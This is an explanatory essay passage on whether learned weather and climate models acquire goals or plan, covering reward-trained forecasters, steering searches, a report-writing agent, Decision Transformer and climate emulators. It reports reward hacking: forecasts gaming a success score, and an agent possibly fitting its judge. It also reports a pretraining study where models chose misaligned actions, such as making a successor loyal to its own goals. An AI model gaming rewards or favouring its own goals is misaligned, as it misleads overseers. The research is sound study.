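In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation by training versions of FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5), then having each version forecast real category 5 storms. The version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean basin could not forecast them accurately, although removing them did not worsen its forecasts of ordinary weather. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one basin, the network could still forecast them there with some skill. It could apply what it had learned about strong storms in other basins, but could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

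Record-breaking weather tests the same ability outside the laboratory. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics model still beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to forecast less extreme values than what occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the opposite result for heat. The three learned models in the 2025 study each give a single forecast, and their losses favour forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. Records are far from the middle, so the choice of loss may explain part of the earlier failure.

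The tests of physics and the tests of extremes both indicate that learned weather models contain real knowledge of how the atmosphere develops and can apply it to situations that no one has observed. They also indicate that this knowledge becomes unreliable for very small disturbances and for storms stronger than any in the training data. Because such knowledge would be equally useful for planning and for forecasting, its presence does not show which of the two a network is doing.

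### Searching for the state that fits best

Weather services already run an optimizer before every physics forecast. Data assimilation, the procedure that produces an analysis, searches for the starting state that best fits both the latest observations and the previous short-range forecast. Take a single temperature. The short-range forecast is 10 degrees, with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer reads 13, with a typical error of 1. The program looks for the temperature x that minimizes

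J(x) = (x − 10)² / 2² + (x − 13)² / 1².

It starts x at 10 and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers J. With suitable steps, x goes from 10 to 11.2, 11.8, 12.1 and so on, and settles at 12.4. This is closer to the thermometer's reading because the thermometer is more reliable. The real calculation adjusts millions of numbers together. ECMWF's version also runs a forecast from each candidate state, so the state must fit observations spread over several hours.

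This program selects its output by a score, but it has no preference for warm weather. If the thermometer had read 5, the program would have output 6.

A learned model can replace the physics model in such a search. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes tracing errors back through a small version of GraphCast over up to 32 days to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. In both this work and the search for the worst starting errors in FuXi, the optimizer is a program that researchers wrote around the network, not an inner optimizer that the network learned.

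GraphCast has little need to search for its starting state, since it receives a finished analysis. ECMWF's AI-DOP, the prototype that trains only on observations, has to work directly from incomplete and inaccurate readings, and WeatherNext 3 also takes in some raw observations. Such networks may have to learn something equivalent to data assimilation, but they could do it without a search. If the forecast and the thermometer in the example always have the same typical errors, the best estimate is always 0.2 × forecast + 0.8 × reading, and a network can store those two weights. Both methods give 12.4, so the output does not show which one a network uses. Searching becomes more useful when the number and reliability of the readings vary a lot from case to case.

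Work on other sequence models shows that networks can learn to search in this way. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave small transformers lists of examples that followed a hidden linear rule, with a new rule for each list, and had them predict the answer for one more case. They proved that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent, the same procedure that moved x towards 12.4, to fit a rule to the examples. When they trained such a layer, it learned to do almost exactly what the layer they had built by hand for the proof did. In a follow-up the same year, they found similar procedures in transformers trained to predict the next item in simple sequences.

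These networks minimize the mismatch between a rule and the examples they are given, and with different examples they fit a different rule just as readily. A weather model with this kind of inner optimizer would fit a calm day or a cyclone depending on the readings, just as the assimilation program settles at 12.4 or at 6. Researchers who found an inner optimizer in a weather model would therefore still have to find out what it minimizes before concluding that the model has a preference about the weather.

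Von Oswald and colleagues used small networks and simple tasks, so their results show that such a search is possible, but not that AI-DOP or GraphCast contains one. An inner search would produce the steady improvement from round to round that Beylich and colleagues found, but so would ordinary calculation in layers.

### What a search for planning would measure

Features for storms are not evidence for or against planning, since any storm forecaster needs them. In GraphCast, the place to look for planning is a rollout, and at least four measurements would help:

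- **Looking ahead.** Researchers could train a probe on the activity during the first six-hour step to predict the weather two days later. It would succeed to some extent regardless, because today's weather largely determines the weather in two days. The informative comparison is with a version of GraphCast trained only on single steps. If the probe did clearly better on the version trained on rollouts, that version might be computing something about later steps in advance.
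- **Alternatives.** When a cyclone could turn north or south, a network that compares forecasts should represent the two tracks separately before settling on an output. A blurred average also contains traces of both tracks, so researchers would have to show that they can alter one without the other.
- **Use.** If the network does represent the weather two days ahead, researchers could change that representation, leave the representation of the present weather alone, and see whether the first forecast changes. A planner's forecast should change in a way that makes the favoured outcome more likely in the rest of the rollout.
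- **Ranking.** Researchers would then need to know what makes an outcome favoured. If it is low forecast error, the first forecast should change only where this makes later forecasts more accurate. A preference for calm weather would still push the forecasts towards calm where that increases the error, even after a correction for blur.

Researchers would also need to validate these tests. They could build a small forecasting network with a known search inside it and check that their methods find it. Without that check, a negative result would be weak evidence that a model does no search, because the features differ so much from one autoencoder to the next.

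None of the studies of trained weather models described here made these measurements. Liu et al. and Beylich et al. recorded only single steps, in which there is no later step to plan for. MacMillan and Ouellette, and Gu and Last, did change features during rollouts, but they measured the resulting storms and forecast errors, not whether an expected later outcome had influenced an earlier forecast. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely applied mechanistic interpretability to weather models for any purpose.

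## What happens when a reward, a search or an agent is added

We can judge whether a network has goals by looking inside it, or by keeping the weather data, changing what surrounds the network, and seeing where a goal appears. Since 2025 researchers have made such changes for practical reasons. They have rewarded forecasting models for correctly forecasting extreme weather, searched for small disturbances that would weaken a storm, and trained language models to look up weather data and write reports.

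### Rewarding a forecaster for catching extremes

Li and colleagues designed WeatherCraft so that reinforcement learning could adjust it after ordinary training. The program turns each day's global weather into 37,800 tokens, each one of 64,000 possible codes, much as a language model splits text into word pieces. The network takes two days of weather and computes probabilities for the next day's tokens, and the program samples a forecast from those probabilities. It can therefore calculate how likely any forecast was, and training can raise or lower that likelihood.

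One version learned to forecast the weather behind unusually warm seas. Its training repeated these steps:

1. From a past date, the program draws two forecasts for the first three days. Each splits in two on day 4 and again on day 7, which gives eight ten-day forecasts with partly shared beginnings.
2. The winds, air temperatures and pressures of each forecast drive a separate ocean model, whose weights stay fixed. It predicts the temperature of the sea surface.
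3. The program marks where the predicted sea is unusually warm for the time of year on days 3 to 10, and compares this with the recorded ocean. The reward is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), which meteorologists call the critical success index.
4. The program compares each branch with its sibling and makes the tokens of the better branch more likely.

Suppose the four forecasts that start from one of the first branches have an average reward of 0.57, the other four average 0.55, and the standard deviation of all eight rewards is 0.02. That branch gets a credit of (0.57 − 0.55) / 0.02 = +1 and the other gets −1. On days 4 and 7 the program compares only branches with the same past, so it credits a good beginning separately from a lucky ending. It also penalizes the network for drifting far from its original probabilities.

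The forecast for the first three days is thus credited for its effects up to day 10, whereas GraphCast was trained on forecasts only three days ahead. The program does not have to trace errors back through the whole chain, a calculation that chaos eventually ruins. But the credit is crude, because a single number applies to all 113,400 tokens of those three days.

Li and colleagues made 100 adjustments using 400 past dates. Over 128 test starts from 2020 to 2022, the ocean score rose from 0.55605 to 0.55979. That closed 7.38% of the gap to the ocean model's score with recorded weather, which works out to about 0.607. Giving every token in a forecast the same credit closed only 3.13%. A separate version, rewarded for forecasting warm and cold spells on land, improved from 0.1767 to 0.1822.

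The forecasts got slightly worse in other respects. The average weather error rose by 1.2% in the ocean version and 1.0% in the land version. The error in sea-surface temperature rose from 0.3849 to 0.3864 °C, even though the reward depended on that temperature.

The scoring rule may explain part of this. Suppose 100 places become unusually warm, and a forecast marks 80 places, 60 of them correctly. It scores 60 / (60 + 40 + 20) = 0.50. If it marks 20 more places that each have a 40% chance of being warm, it gains about 8 hits and 12 false alarms, and the score rises to 68 / (68 + 32 + 32) = 0.52, even though most of the new calls are wrong. At a score of 0.18, as on land, any call with more than about a 15% chance of being right tends to raise the score. A network that learned to exaggerate extremes would therefore gain reward and lose accuracy. It would have been rewarded for maps that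 show heat, whether or not the sea was hot, though it might look as if it preferred hot seas.

The ocean model can lead to the same result in another way. If it warms its simulated sea too slowly, a forecast with air that is too warm would correct the mistake and earn more reward than an accurate one. The network could in principle even beat 0.607 by forecasting weather that never happened. In the terms of the causal diagrams, this reward creates a control incentive only on the simulated sea.

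### A reward for rain in the right place

*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026) describes FitzRoy, Apple's model for forecasting rain in the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. FitzRoy also works with tokens, filling in a blank grid over several rounds to produce a complete rain map. After ordinary training, the developers had it generate several maps for the same hour, scored them against radar-based rain records, and adjusted the model to make the better-scoring maps more likely.

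The main part of the reward is the fractions skill score, which compares how much of each 25-kilometre neighbourhood has rain above some threshold. For a single neighbourhood, with a forecast fraction f and an observed fraction o, it is

1 − (f − o)² / (f² + o²).

If heavy rain falls on 20% of the neighbourhood and the forecast puts it on a different 20%, the score is a perfect 1. If the forecast puts it on only 10%, the score is 0.8. A sharp storm forecast in slightly the wrong place is therefore no longer penalized twice. The other part of the reward is the frequency bias, the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed ones, which should be 1. It penalizes a model that raises its score by forecasting rain too often, which the reward for WeatherCraft did not do directly.

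Of the components that Sener and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning improved the forecasts most, especially for heavy rain. Forecasts also improved at rain thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that the reward did not use, so FitzRoy's gains were not limited to the score it was trained on. Its maps still showed rain at a realistic frequency and in patterns of realistic sizes. This does not contradict the WeatherCraft result, because Li and colleagues measured average error instead of realism.

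The complete system predicted extreme rain 19 hours before the Texas Hill Country floods of July 2025, but slightly overestimated the amount. Sener and colleagues say that overestimating an extreme event is better than underestimating it, because it puts emergency services on alert. Developers could build that preference into the reward by penalizing misses more than false alarms. The model would then forecast more rain because of how people respond to forecasts, but only the developers would have reasoned about those responses.

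### Letting a network choose its steps

Pangu-Weather uses a rule written by its developers to pick the longest step that fits in the time left to forecast. *ARROW* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces such a rule with a learned scheduler. Its forecasting network can move ahead 6, 12 or 24 hours, and a second network selects the step based on the current predicted weather, the date and the time remaining.

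The scheduler learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each option:

value of a step = reward for that step + γ × value of the best next step,

where γ sets how much later rewards count. The reward is the forecast error with a minus sign, plus a penalty for each step taken. Tian and colleagues alternated between training the scheduler and fine-tuning the forecasting network's output stage on the schedules it chose.

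This scheduler comes closer to having a goal than anything inside the five models. It passes the mechanism check because it estimates how well each of three options would turn out and picks the best. Its goal concerns only the forecast's total error.

Even this narrow goal does not quite match what the developers wanted. With 24 hours remaining, for example, four six-hour steps might have errors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, while one 24-hour step might have an error of 2.0. The short steps give the better final forecast, but the scheduler gets a higher reward for the long step because the program adds up the errors from every step, and those of the short steps total 5.2.

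In forecasts of 2018 weather, the scheduler used six-hour steps less often for forecasts of nearly 15 days than for forecasts of five days. Tian and colleagues explain this as a sensible trade-off, because errors build up over many short steps. The way the reward adds up errors would also discourage six-hour steps in longer forecasts. Still, for temperature 138 hours ahead, the scheduler's learned schedules beat random ones, six-hour steps throughout, and Pangu-Weather's rule.

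### What it would take to reward changing the weather

All three systems learned from rewards, but each reward compares a forecast with a record of past weather, which no forecast can change. The same would be true if a model were rewarded for pleasant weather. A reward computed from the records would be the same for every forecast for a given date, and one computed from the forecasts would teach the model to predict sunshine regardless of the actual weather.

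For a reward to pay for changing the weather, someone would have to act on the forecasts in a way that affects the weather, and the reward would have to depend on the weather that followed. Take the agency that sprays clouds when a model forecasts rain, which raises the chance of rain from 40% to 90%. Suppose the model now gives a plain forecast of "rain" or "dry" and earns a point whenever it is right:

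| Where training takes place | "Rain" is right | "Dry" is right | Forecast that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On records from before the spraying | 40% | 60% | Dry |
| In live use, with spraying after "rain" | 90% | 60% | Rain |

The network and the reward formula are the same in both rows. In live use, training would favour "rain" because that forecast helps cause rain. Like the Pong player, the network would not need to represent how its output did this.

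Live training would also be slow. Li and colleagues' program scored 3,200 forecasts in its 50 rounds, eight for each starting date. An agency that issued one forecast a day would need almost nine years to collect as many scores.

### Searching for a push that weakens a cyclone

From 1962 to 1981, American aircraft in Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them, but nobody could confirm that the seeding worked. Japan's Moonshot research programme now funds work on reducing the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. It supported two recent studies that start from a desired outcome and search for a disturbance that would produce it.

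Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, worked with a physics model, not a learned one. They adapted data assimilation by putting a wish in place of the measurement. Suppose the model predicts a central pressure of 955 hPa in an hour's time, with a typical error of 2, and the researchers want 960, since a higher pressure means a weaker storm. With a weight of 1 on the wish, the program minimizes

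J(x) = (x − 955)² / 2² + (x − 960)² / 1²,

and the answer is 0.2 × 955 + 0.8 × 960 = 959. The program then looks for a small change to the present air that would lead there. It runs 100 slightly different simulations an hour ahead. If the simulations with drier air in some spot tend to end with a weaker storm, it proposes drying the air in that spot.

The formula has the same form as in ordinary data assimilation, but its second number is a desired value instead of, say, a thermometer reading. This turns a search for what the weather is into a search for how to change it.

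The experiment used one simulated cyclone as the "real" storm. The controller observed it only through imperfect simulated measurements. It could remove water vapour from the air just above the sea once an hour for three days. Sawada and colleagues tried six limits on how widely it could intervene, and the storm weakened under all but the tightest. The tighter limits concentrated the drying about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre, which reduced the thunderstorms around the eye.

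The controller passes the behavioural check more clearly than any learned weather model. It makes a new forecast every hour and reduces its interventions as the pressure approaches the target. If drying the air strengthened the storm in the simulation, the controller would stop drying it. But the physics model it uses is an ordinary weather simulator, and being part of a controller doesn't make it any more goal-directed.

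Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone. Their simulated storm sat over a uniform ocean, dense measurements were available every hour, and the same physics model produced both the storm and the controller's forecasts. The interventions at any one time could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. But they would still have to cut evaporation there by roughly a quarter to a half and move as the storm developed.

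### Steering GenCast away from rain

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, applied the same idea to a learned model. GenCast normally turns noise into a forecast without working out what the candidate would lead to. Their method adds that calculation:

1. GenCast begins to produce the state 12 hours ahead, which is when the intervention would take place.
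2. At almost every noise level, the program takes the current estimate of that state and uses GenCast to forecast the rain over the following 12 hours.
3. It works out which small changes to the estimate would reduce the average rain in a chosen region, and shifts the estimate that way.
4. When the noise is gone, the program subtracts the state that GenCast would have produced without steering. The difference in wind and temperature is the proposed disturbance.

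Ueyama and colleagues tested this on all 219 cases of extreme rain in 2022 that met their threshold. Gentle steering reduced the forecast rain in the target region by 31% on average, and the strongest steering by 85%. Some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, so protecting one town could flood another nearby.

The method was compared with an adversarial attack, a search for small changes to a network's input that make its output go wrong. The attack reduced the rain by 95%, but in some cases the rain vanished and did not reappear nearby. It also disturbed the forecast outside the target region more than four times as much as the strongest steering. Its largest changes were high in the atmosphere, where they should have little effect on this kind of rain. Searching only for the wanted result can find a weakness in the predictor instead of a way to change the weather.

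The steering method is less prone to this because it keeps the disturbed state close to weather that is likely according to GenCast. Its changes were concentrated in the lower and middle atmosphere, where heavy rain forms. In the examples shown, the changes also reduced the rain when the researchers applied them to GraphCast's input, clearly in India and Brazil and partly in Japan. This is encouraging, but GraphCast and GenCast were trained on the same reanalysis and may share its errors.

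Ueyama and colleagues have not tried the method in a physics model, which would be a better test. They warn that a disturbance might quickly die away in such a model if its winds, temperatures and pressures are out of balance. Tests have also shown that Pangu-Weather badly underestimates how fast tiny disturbances grow, which is another reason for doubt. The method shows how to change a forecast of rain, but nobody yet knows whether it would work on real weather.

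The steering doesn't change GenCast's weights, so the model makes the same forecasts as before when the steering is turned off. The goal is in the formula the researchers added to calculate average rain. Reversing the formula's sign would make the program search for ways to increase the rain instead of reduce it.

### An agent that reads the forecast

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen language models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, to write weather reports for the continental United States. The model chooses what to look up and writes short programs that fetch weather data, compare them with historical averages, draw maps or track storms. It receives the results, including any error messages, and continues until it submits a report.

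One of its tools supplies forecasts by returning the weather that ERA5 records for the requested future time, rather than by running a weather model. Yu and colleagues chose this so they could study the report writing without the effects of forecast errors. An earlier version of the environment offered a neural weather model, and the same kind of agent could use one.

The reward compares each of the agent's reports with the one that National Weather Service forecasters wrote for the same date. A second language model scores the agent's report on six criteria, such as whether it puts the most important hazards first. This judge also splits both reports into individual claims and checks each claim against the other report. Suppose the agent's report makes 20 claims, of which the official report supports 9, contradicts 3 and does not address 8. Its precision is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. If it covers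 6 of the 15 claims in the official report, its recall is 0.40. Together, these give a score of 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 / (0.75 + 0.40) = 0.52. The 8 claims that the official report does not address do not lower this part of the reward.

A language model can write a plausible weather report without looking at any data. Yu and colleagues blocked this shortcut by having the program give a fixed penalty to any report written without reading both the current weather and a forecast.

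Training raised the smaller model's score by 26% and the larger model's by 13%, averaged over both kinds of score and three judges. The larger model then scored 2.7% higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The smaller model's claim score rose by 67% according to the judge used in training, and by 24% and 60% according to the two others, so some of the gain may come from fitting how that judge scores rather than from better reports. People also find the claims hard to judge. When three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims, any two of them agreed on only 46% to 57%.

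Unlike GraphCast, the agent can act by running programs, remember what it has found while working on a report, and decide what to compute next. It can also adapt without further training. If a program fails, the agent can write another, and someone could tell it in plain words that a tool no longer works. It therefore has a much better chance than GraphCast of passing the behavioural check with its weights fixed.

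The agent has learned to aim for a report that scores well against an official one. Since the official reports are also on file, training does not reward the agent for influencing the weather or the people who read about it. A live service that rewarded the agent for readers' reactions would remove that protection, even if its weather data and forecasting tool stayed the same.

### Where the goal sits, and whether the predictor changes

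A goal can enter through the predictor's training, a search or scheduler that runs alongside the predictor, or an agent that uses its forecasts.

| System | Outcome sought | What selects for it | Change to the weather predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherCraft | Agreement with recorded extremes | The training procedure | Yes, slight changes to its weights |
| FitzRoy | Agreement with recorded rain | The training procedure | Yes, in the part that draws rain maps |
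| ARROW | Low total forecast error | A learned scheduler | Yes, in its output stage |
| Cyclone control | A weaker simulated cyclone | A search around a physics model | None |
| Steered GenCast | Less rain in one region | A search around a learned model | None |
| Zephyrus-R1 | A report that scores well | A language model | No predictor, only recorded weather |

WeatherCraft and FitzRoy are the most direct test of whether a reward gives a weather model a goal. Reinforcement learning changed their forecasts, as a different loss would have, but nothing in the results suggests that either model began to pursue an outcome in the atmosphere. So replacing the loss with a reward does not seem to be enough to create such a goal, as long as the reward still depends on a fixed record.

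The evidence is limited because the reward training was light. WeatherCraft received only 100 small adjustments, and in both models a penalty kept the network close to its original form. Heavier training might produce different internal workings. WeatherCraft before and after reward training would be a good comparison for the proposed planning tests, since the two versions share a design and differ only in the reward.

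The searches matter more for the plan to build AI that only predicts. Without retraining GenCast, Ueyama and colleagues added a formula for the outcome they wanted and a procedure for working backwards from it. The search took about eight seconds per event. The hardest part of the planner to build, a model of how the atmosphere develops, already existed, and anyone can download it. Developers who had established that a predictor had no goals would still have to control what other people attached to it.

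## What changes with longer horizons and with data made by people

AI that only predicts would be most useful for questions about people and about the years ahead. The five weather models deal with neither, since they forecast days ahead from records of air and water. Learned climate models extend the horizon to centuries but still learn from physical data. Language models and a system called Decision Transformer learn from records of what people or game players did, but they learn to predict only one small step, as GraphCast mostly does.

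### Running the atmosphere for a thousand years

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, forecasts in six-hour steps on a one-degree grid. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 450 million parameters and a training loss that covers only two steps, or 12 hours. During a run, the program supplies the network with sunlight, sea-surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration, and forces the totals of dry air and water to balance.

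Watt-Meyer and colleagues started ACE2 from the weather of January 1940 and ran it for 81 years, about 59,000 times the span covered by its training loss. It followed the yearly changes in global temperature closely, with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). It was given the sea temperatures, which made this easier, and most of those years were in its training data. In another test, ACE2 ran for 1,000 years with the same seasonal cycle of inputs every year, and its errors did not grow.

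ACE2 also made mistakes. It produced 28% more tropical cyclones than ERA5 contains. The researchers also tested a version trained on a physics model's output, holding carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the sea warmed as it really did. Much of the warming near the ground disappeared, although the warmer sea should have caused most of it.

DLESyM, from the University of Washington, also predicts sea surface temperature. In *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation*, Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 3.5 million parameters for the air and one with 0.8 million for the sea. The loss covered one day for the air and eight days for the sea. In a simulation, the air network runs for four days over an unchanging sea. The sea network then uses the resulting winds, pressures and outgoing heat to update the sea temperature, and the cycle repeats.

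A simulation of 1,000 years took 730,000 runs of the air network and about 12 hours on one GPU. The average temperature hardly drifted. In January of the simulated year 3016, a sharply defined winter storm formed off Newfoundland. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, occurred roughly every four years, as in reality, but was too weak.

Some copies of DLESyM are less stable. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) ran 200 simulations of 90 years each with retrained versions in *Long-Range Distillation*, and about 14% of the runs became unstable before the end. The original versions stayed stable for 100 years from the same starting states.

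### Why the climate outlasts the forecast

DLESyM's storm of 3016 is an example of the kind of storm that occurs in January. It is not a forecast of a real storm, because the date is far beyond the two-week limit on forecasting particular days.

A model can be wrong about every day and still be right about the climate. A simple example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole-number part. If the starting number is known only to within 0.001, the result after ten doublings could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because 0.001 × 2¹⁰ is more than 1. Yet from almost any starting number, half the results are below 0.5 in the long run. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) uses long-run statistics of this kind, instead of exact paths, as the target for learned models of chaotic systems.

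A low error on each step is not enough to get these statistics right. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations based on rising warm air. One network's average error was below 5%, but its long runs followed paths that the true system almost never takes. They then trained it to also match how the system's motion responds to small changes in the state. By one standard measure, the distance between the network's long-run distribution and the true one fell from 19.0 to 0.7.

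DLESyM's short training horizon probably helps keep its storms sharp, because little uncertainty builds up in a single day, so minimizing squared error involves little averaging over possible outcomes. GraphCast was trained on longer rollouts, which made its forecasts blurrier.

After about ten days, models designed for weather forecasts often do worse than predicting the average for the time of year, according to a benchmark cited in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026). Their simulated weather may still be realistic. If a quantity has a variance of 1, always predicting its average gives an expected squared error of 1, while predicting a realistic but unrelated value gives 2, because the forecast and the outcome both vary. Beucler and colleagues want developers to check climate statistics directly, since a lower short-range error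 does not guarantee a better simulated climate.

### Whether a longer horizon brings a goal

Physics models produce steady climates without a target temperature, so a simulated climate that keeps the same average temperature for 1,000 years need not come from a model that works like a thermostat. DLESyM's training did not reward steadiness over centuries, so a network would not have scored better in training by choosing its steps to keep the climate steady.

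Watt-Meyer and colleagues did use long-range results to choose the final version of ACE2. They picked the one that best reproduced 1940–2000 in a long run, which favoured networks whose early steps had good effects decades later. But choosing among a few finished versions shapes a network far less than adjusting every parameter thousands of times, and the choice still depended on agreement with a fixed record.

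Martin and colleagues trained a network with a loss that measures forecast error weeks ahead. The network predicts in one step, for example, the average weather of a week that is four weeks away. ERA5 has too few independent examples for this, so they first trained on about 15,000 years of weather simulated by DLESyM and then fine-tuned on ERA5. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate as those of ECMWF's ensemble. The network makes no intermediate forecasts, so it has no early step that could influence a later one.

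The broadest comparison so far is *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight learned climate models the real sea temperatures of 1979–2024. One of the models advances a month at a time. Another generates each snapshot from the sea temperatures and other inputs without stepping forward in time. Several underestimated the recent warming, and the models' results differed when the researchers made the oceans 2 or 4 degrees warmer. The researchers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because a network can use its steady rise to infer the date and memorize when past El Niños happened.

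These are failures to generalize, and none of them looks like the pursuit of an outcome. However, the researchers compared simulated climates with recorded ones and did not look for planning inside the networks. Their results are evidence against goals that would distort the simulated climate, but this comparison would not have detected a goal that left the climate statistics intact.

### Predicting someone who has a goal

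Suppose a program predicts how people walk through a town. Half of them are going to the bakery and half to the station. At the first fork, 90% of the bakery-goers turn left, compared with 20% of the others. At the second fork, 95% of the bakery-goers turn right, compared with 10% of the others.

A program that ignores the first turn gives a right turn at the second fork a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.53. A second program uses the first turn. If the person turned left, it can calculate that they are going to the bakery with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. It then gives a right turn at the second fork a probability of 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.80. Training rewards the second program because it predicts better.

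The program could also have memorized that 80% of people who turn left then turn right, without representing the bakery. The two methods give different predictions when roadworks close the usual street. People still find their way to the bakery, and a program that keeps track of destinations can predict the detour. Training on records of goal-seekers therefore favors a model of goals most when circumstances vary.

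Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, also stress that a network can predict movement well without representing what people want. They simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places, with known preferences and known beliefs about which places were open. Their network had to estimate both before predicting a destination. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preference with another, the predicted destinations shifted towards the newly preferred kind of place. But they had given the network the true preferences during training, so this does not show that a network would learn preferences from ordinary next-step training.

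The program could also control a delivery robot by moving it one predicted step at a time. If the robot's first moves resemble those of someone going to the bakery, the program predicts more such moves, and the robot goes to the bakery. A program that has learned about destinations would also steer the robot around the roadworks. The robot would then pass the behavioural check for a goal, although training had rewarded the program only for accurate predictions.

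Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make the same exception in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They expect a pure predictor not to take actions that would make the world easier to predict, unless it is predicting an agent that would take them. A network trained on weather data has no such agent to imitate, because weather systems don't pursue goals.

### Asking a predictor for success

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this effect deliberately in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a network on recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. For each moment, a record contains the situation, the action taken and the return, which is the total reward still to come in that attempt. The network learns to predict the action. To use it, an operator enters the return they want. The program then carries out the predicted action, lowers the requested return by any reward received,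 and repeats.

In one test, the player passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. The 10,000 training records came from random play, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. When given success as its target, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts. A network trained to imitate the same records without being given their total rewards succeeded in 1.6%.

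The request works by changing which players the network predicts. Suppose 10% of random players pick up the key, and 31% of those reach the door. The best prediction for a random player is a 10% chance of picking up the key. But every player who reaches the door has picked up the key, so the best prediction for a player who will succeed is 100%.

So a model can show goal-seeking behaviour even if nobody in its data was seeking that goal. The random players were not trying to reach the door. The goal came from the returns attached to the records and from the operator's request. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) describes a similar division, in which a network learns from aimless movement which places lead to which, and a planner adds the goal later.

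The records made by people contained actions, unlike ERA5. Developers could label each ERA5 state with the rainfall of the following ten days and ask a weather model for a dry spell. The model would predict the kind of weather that precedes one, but the request could not make the real weather drier, because the model's outputs are not actions.

Decision Transformer is also imperfect at achieving the return requested of it. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns rose with requested returns and, in some tasks, matched them almost exactly. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports a significant gap between requested and achieved returns in several later variants. According to *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), the original model often misses the requested return when the data contain few examples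 of it.

Chance also causes a problem. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a request for 10 leads the network to gamble, which earns only 1 on average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) reviews earlier work on this tendency to rely on luck.

### Changing one per cent of a language model's data

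People write for a purpose, such as to persuade or explain, so a language model can predict text better if it tracks what the writer wants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the training text also affects a model's choices. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models to predict the next token, all with the same network and loss. They gave some models about 1% extra data, made up of invented articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

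They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. One question, for example, was whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. Some questions matched the scenarios in the added documents, while others covered material that the researchers had held back. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

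| Training text | Matched questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% are little evidence of a preference either way. The increase from the documents about bad behaviour also did not carry over to the held-back questions. The fall to 9% and 6% is much clearer, and it largely persisted after further training as an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose scores had fallen chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

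A small change in the data can therefore change which outcomes a network favours in its answers, even when the network and the loss stay the same. But the models only answered questions and did not have to act. They may have been predicting how an AI assistant character would answer, without any lasting goal of their own.

### Human purpose in air-quality data

Aurora's air-quality forecasts involve both physical processes and human behavior. Winds carry the pollutants and sunlight changes them, but much of the pollution comes from people driving to work or heating their homes.

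One way to estimate how much purpose such data reveal is to ask how much knowing that purpose would improve a forecast. Knowing a walker's destination helps a great deal in the town, but knowing one driver's destination is almost useless for forecasting a city's air pollution, because thousands of cars produce it. The forecaster needs to know that traffic peaks at eight in the morning and falls at weekends, and it can learn that pattern the same way it learns the daily cycle of temperature.

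Purpose would be more visible if people responded to the pollution. Suppose a city bans half its cars whenever a pollutant passes 80 units. The record would then contain days when pollution falls faster than wind alone would clear it. A network could learn this as a rule about 80 units, but if the city later lowered the limit to 60, only a network that had learned the city's goal could predict the change.

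Even a network that had learned the city's policy could only predict the effect of a ban, not order one. Nothing in Aurora's published results suggests that it pursues cleaner or dirtier air, though its developers tested its accuracy and did not test for such a goal.

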